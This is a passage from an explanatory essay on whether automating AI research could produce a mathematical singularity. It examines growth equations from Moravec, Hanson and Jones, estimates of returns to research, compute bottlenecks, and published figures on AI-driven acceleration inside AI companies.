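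Ord expects a floor because the important feedback loops are slow. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the way developers train it takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements if the rest didn't change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that delay becomes the limit as research output grows, although progress may slow sooner if research is hard to coordinate or run in parallel.

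*The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves a related result for a continuous model in which research labour depends on the AI systems of a fixed time D earlier, because new systems take that long to deploy. In this model, any delay above zero prevents a singularity, however strong the feedback. The proof divides time into steps of length D. Labour during each step depends only on capability in the previous step, which is finite, so capability stays finite to the end of the step. The same reasoning then applies to the next step.

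The theorem requires all the feedback through research labour to pass through the delay. It doesn't cover systems with an additional, instantaneous feedback, or delays that shrink. Ord notes that a singularity is possible if the delays approach zero fast enough. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) studies blow-up when the feedback has a range of delays instead of a single fixed one.

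Growth in the delayed model can still be faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and the paper's illustrative feedback strength, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system at 100 times its starting level would then reach about 10,000 times its starting level after 6.4 months, and 100 million times after another 6.4 months. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stayed at that pace, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

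## Does real research supply the feedback that the equations assume?

Moravec's equations assume that doubling computing power doubles the speed at which computers produce knowledge. On 19 November 1999, Finney questioned this assumption on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. He accepted the mathematics, having recently posted similar equations himself, but objected that it left out diminishing returns and friction. Another member, Bill Brown, thought diminishing returns were a long way off. He argued that making computers faster was more like making factories more efficient than making airplanes faster, because engineers can get around physical limits by trying a different approach.

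Three days after Finney's post, Hanson replied that there was a more serious problem. Anyone can write down equations, some with singularities and some without, but economists had spent fifty years finding out which ones describe growth. He wanted people to start from those, and gave an example:

dY/dt = F₁^a₁ × F₂^a₂ × F₃^a₃ × ...

Here Y is total output, each F is the amount of one input (physical capital, technology, population and so on), and each exponent a is below 1. If there are two inputs, each with an exponent of 0.6, doubling one makes output grow 52% faster, and doubling both makes it grow 2.3 times as fast. So each input can have diminishing returns on its own while all of them together have increasing returns, which happens when the exponents add up to more than 1. Hanson's question about computers was whether they would raise the sum above 1.

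Increasing returns lead to a singularity only if the inputs grow with output. If every input is proportional to Y, the right-hand side scales as Y raised to the sum of the exponents, and any sum above 1 produces a singularity. A fixed input adds nothing to that sum.

A weakness of Hanson's advice is that economists have sometimes chosen their equations to avoid singularities. Sandberg describes a paper that required that knowledge neither become infinite in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. For dX/dt = gX^φ, φ above 1 violates the first condition and φ below 1 violates the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objected that a simple model can be useful without holding for all time. The popularity of exponential growth in published models is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

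### The standard model

Many recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ (lambda) describes returns to research effort. Jones's model has λ no higher than 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers and β above 0, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones explained its actual exponential growth by an exponentially growing population.

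AI closes the loop because better technology also enlarges the workforce. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and keep the amount of hardware constant. Doubling A then lets the same hardware do twice as much research labour, so L is proportional to A and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

This has a singularity when the exponent is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β, or equivalently a returns ratio λ/β above 1. Moravec's computers-only case has λ = 1 and β = 0, which gives an exponent of 2 and the equation dV/dt = V². If ideas got harder to find at a rate of β = 0.5, the exponent would be 1.5, which would still produce a singularity. At β = 1, growth would only be exponential.

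The returns ratio also determines how many researchers it takes to keep growth steady while technology doubles. Their number must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ), which is about 1.41 for a ratio of 2 and about 2.4 for a ratio of 0.8. Fully automated research provides twice as many researchers, which is more than enough at a ratio of 2 but too few at 0.8.

Different authors use the letter *r* for different things. Ord's paper uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while most of the work on AI research uses it for the ratio λ/β. The threshold is 1 either way, but the values usually differ. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 give an exponent of 1.3 and a ratio of 2.

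### Estimates from past research

Historical data can in principle provide the returns ratio, λ/β. If technology grows at a steady rate *g* while the research workforce grows at a steady rate *n*, the Jones equation requires λn = βg, so the ratio is g/n. This equals the number of times technology doubled divided by the number of times the research workforce doubled over the same period. Such data determine only the ratio, not λ and β separately.

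Moravec assumed that a constant number of people could sustain Moore's law, which amounts to β = 0. The history of computer hardware contradicts this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors showing that in hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress required substantially more research labour over time.

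But hardware research doesn't necessarily fall below the threshold. On Moravec's figures, computing power doubled at least every two years from the 1950s on, or at least 15 times in 30 years, a 33,000-fold increase. With a returns ratio of 1, the research workforce would also have had to grow 33,000-fold. The whole US research workforce took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Even if the chip research workforce had grown that much in only 30 years, it would have doubled about 6.6 times while computing power doubled 15 times, giving a ratio of about 2.3. This is a rough estimate, and it credits researchers with gains that partly came from spending on factories and equipment.

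The feedback loop for hardware is also slow, because new chips need factories. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software, where a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Their working paper's 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. For diminishing returns, they rely mainly on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates of the ratio from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

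In this model the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the infinity, so it has risen tenfold when nine-tenths of the time is gone. A tenfold speed-up after 18 months would put the infinity at month 20. They read the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

Ho and Whitfill are cautious about their central estimates. The uncertainty ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models include values both above and below 1. Research effort is also poorly measured. Counting a field's papers, for example, misses ideas from other fields and academic work that companies use. These omissions can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose software doubles three times while the counted research effort doubles twice, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If the true effort, including the uncounted part, doubled 3.3 times, the ratio would be 0.9. Ho and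 Whitfill conclude that targeted experiments would do more to settle the matter than further analysis of the same data.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* gives the central values from Chan and colleagues as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, for a ratio of 1.386. The exponent in Ord's sense is 1.39, close to the ratio only because β is close to 1. A λ of 1.40 is odd in a Jones model, since it means doubling the research workforce more than doubles its output, which duplicated work can't explain. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β alone would lower the ratio to 0.99, just under the threshold. But data on steady growth determine only the ratio, so a lower λ should come with a lower β.

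The value of λ still affects the timing. In the paper's illustration, software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With λ = 1 and the same ratio, it would take about 23 months.

The paper then lets improvements arrive at random. The spread depends on how large each improvement is:

| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Average time to infinity (months) | Range containing 90% of outcomes (months) | Chance within 12 months |
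|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Luck averages out over many small improvements, but with a few large ones the same average feedback can produce an infinity in seven months or in nearly five years. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured how large an "improvement" is in this sense. The table also assumes that λ and β are known exactly, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether there is a singularity at all.

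### Inputs that AI labour can't replace

The Jones equation implausibly implies that enough researchers could immediately make progress arbitrarily fast. In practice, AI researchers also need computers to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore replaces L in the equation with a function F(K, L) that combines research computing K with labour L.

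The result depends on how well labour can substitute for computing. In a simple case with poor substitution, research effort is 2KL/(K + L), where K is computing and L is labour. If K and L are both 1, effort is 1. If K stays at 1, effort stays below 2 however much L grows. Once effort stops growing, any β above 0 makes progress slower than exponential. With better substitution, extra labour can make up for the missing computing, and a singularity can occur again in the model.

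Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may get better at it.

Ryan Greenblatt makes the intermediate assumption that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same formula. It has Hanson's form, and when computing is fixed, only the 0.55 exponent on labour remains. Suppose that λ = 1.40 describes what happened when labour and computing grew together. With computing fixed, labour alone would contribute 0.77 under Greenblatt's weights, and the returns ratio would fall from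 1.39 to 0.76. An estimate made while companies were rapidly buying computers could therefore be above the threshold and still overstate what AI labour could do alone.

Data may be another limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can train on their own attempts because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research has some of this advantage, but feedback in biology often comes from slow, noisy experiments.

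Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli separates two kinds of AI progress: gains in capability, which let AI take over more research tasks, and gains in efficiency, which produce more research from the same computing on tasks it already does. With fixed computing and human labour in his model, an intelligence explosion occurs only if each kind of progress is fast enough on its own. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency progress is almost exactly at the threshold. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other parameters combined.

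These models mostly hold hardware fixed, whereas Moravec let the number of computers grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Moravec and to Hanson's advice. Its model links several research sectors, so progress in one helps the others, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to check because, as Chan and colleagues note, there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow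 the rest.

### Measurements inside AI companies

By 2026, AI companies had started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time per human workday in mid-August.

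None of these figures gives the returns ratio, because they describe how much work AI does, not how much progress results or how much harder the next improvement will be. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds that OpenAI was also using more computing power and still depended on human steering.

A closer test is to measure the pace of progress directly, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did for Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

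METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more computing for experiments, and this computing also speeds up progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing also doubles.

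Even a perfect measurement of the speed-up from AI would not determine the ratio, because progress accelerates while AI is taking over more of the work, whatever happens afterwards. If λ were 0.2 lower than β, automation could still produce a large jump in the pace of research, but the pace would then halve with every 32-fold improvement in software. Someone watching the jump could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion. To estimate the ratio, researchers need to know how much software improved and how much each research input grew over the same period. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

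### When a feedback loop breaks

Economists later found a feedback loop that could explain von Foerster's population curve. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which Sandberg describes, technology grows in proportion to both the population and existing technology. Income per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology always leads to more people. Under these assumptions, the population grows at a rate proportional to its square. This is the same equation as Moravec's computers-only case, with people instead of computers.

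The hyperbola failed because improving technology no longer increased the population as the equation required. Sandberg reports the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's interpretation that parents shifted from having many children to investing more in each one.

The AI models make a corresponding assumption that more efficient software always becomes more research labour. Companies could instead use the additional labour for safety work or sell it to customers. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates the effect using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Diverting a constant half of the labour would multiply the time to infinity by about 2.6 without preventing the singularity. To prevent it, the diverted share would have to keep rising with capability, to 47% at ten times the starting level and 85% at a thousand times. Growth would then be exponential. It would be slower than exponential if the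 share kept for research shrank by a higher power of capability.
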